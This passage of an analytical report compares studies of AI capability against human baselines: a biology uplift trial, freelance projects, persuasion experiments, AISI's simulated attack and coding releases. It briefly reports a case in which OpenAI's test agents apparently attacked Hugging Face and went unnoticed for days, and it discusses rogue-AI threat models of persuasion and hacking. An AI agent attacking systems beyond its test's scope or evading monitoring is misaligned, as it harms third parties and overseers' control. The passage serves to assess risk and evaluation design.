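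The standard of success also differs between attackers and freelancers. A success rate of 29.2 per cent counts as a strong result for an attacker, while 15.8 per cent counts as a weak one for a freelancer, though the figures are not very far apart. An attacker can often try again, and ten independent runs at 29.2 per cent would give about a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. A client could also ask for ten versions of a project, but would then have to look through them all, and some projects may be beyond the system however often it tries. Harmful uses of AI may therefore become practical at a level of reliability that most employers would reject. This doesn't hold for every harmful use, because a failed attack can alert the defenders, and a failed laboratory step can use up scarce materials.

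### Models, people and firms

Some of these studies tested AI systems, while others tested what people did with them. AI did the work itself in the persuasion experiments, AISI's simulations, the freelance projects and the research papers. Their results are evidence about particular models with particular software and budgets, so a better model or better software could change the results without anyone learning new skills.

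Participants in the biology trial with access to AI models might have got better advice from the same models if they had known more biology, because they could have asked more precise questions and caught more mistakes. Using AI more didn't seem to help, since the heaviest users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. The trial's evidence about models is also out of date, because the newest ones available were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants received only in August 2025, near the end of the study. A 2026 model might be much more helpful, or might leave novices struggling with the same practical skills, and only another trial could show which.

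The study of coding and releases concerns programmers, firms and users as well as models. A company could double its releases with the AI it already has by approving them faster, although that might also let more faults through. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' behaviour is evidence about the models, while the access they obtained reflects how OpenAI had set up its test. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. Closer monitoring might have stopped the agents sooner, without any change in their intelligence.

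Markets can change before AI can do whole jobs. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, reported that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Clients pay people to do these projects, so their growth doesn't show that AI is doing more of the work alone. It may mean that AI makes some human skills more valuable. Both companies benefit if businesses believe that AI and freelancers work well together.

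### Which humans the systems were compared with

The table gives the baseline in each study and any AI tools that the humans had.

| Study | Human comparison | AI tools for those humans |
|---|---|---|
| Biology trial | Novices with the internet | None |
| Freelance projects | Professionals' finished work | Whatever they used on the original job |
| AI research | The standard of a leading conference, as judged by the original authors | Whatever they used for their own papers |
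| Persuasion | Laypeople, canvassers, debaters and tournament winners | In the follow-up, an AI coach for practice |
| AISI's simulated attack | An earlier AI model rather than humans | Not applicable |
| Hugging Face | None | Not applicable |

The biology trial, unlike the others, compared people who had AI with people who did not. It therefore measured uplift, and even a large effect would not have shown that an AI could do the work alone. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also studied what AI adds to human work, not whether a model can beat a programmer. The Epoch index's formula includes no human baseline, whereas METR measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes humans.

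The coached persuaders most resemble the AI-equipped humans a rogue AI would face, but they used AI only to prepare, and they were trying to persuade others rather than resist persuasion. A better test would give the target of the persuasion an AI adviser that could check claims and point out manipulative arguments during the conversation. An equivalent hacking test would pit an AI attacker against a company's security staff, who would have equally good models and as much time to prepare as they would in practice.
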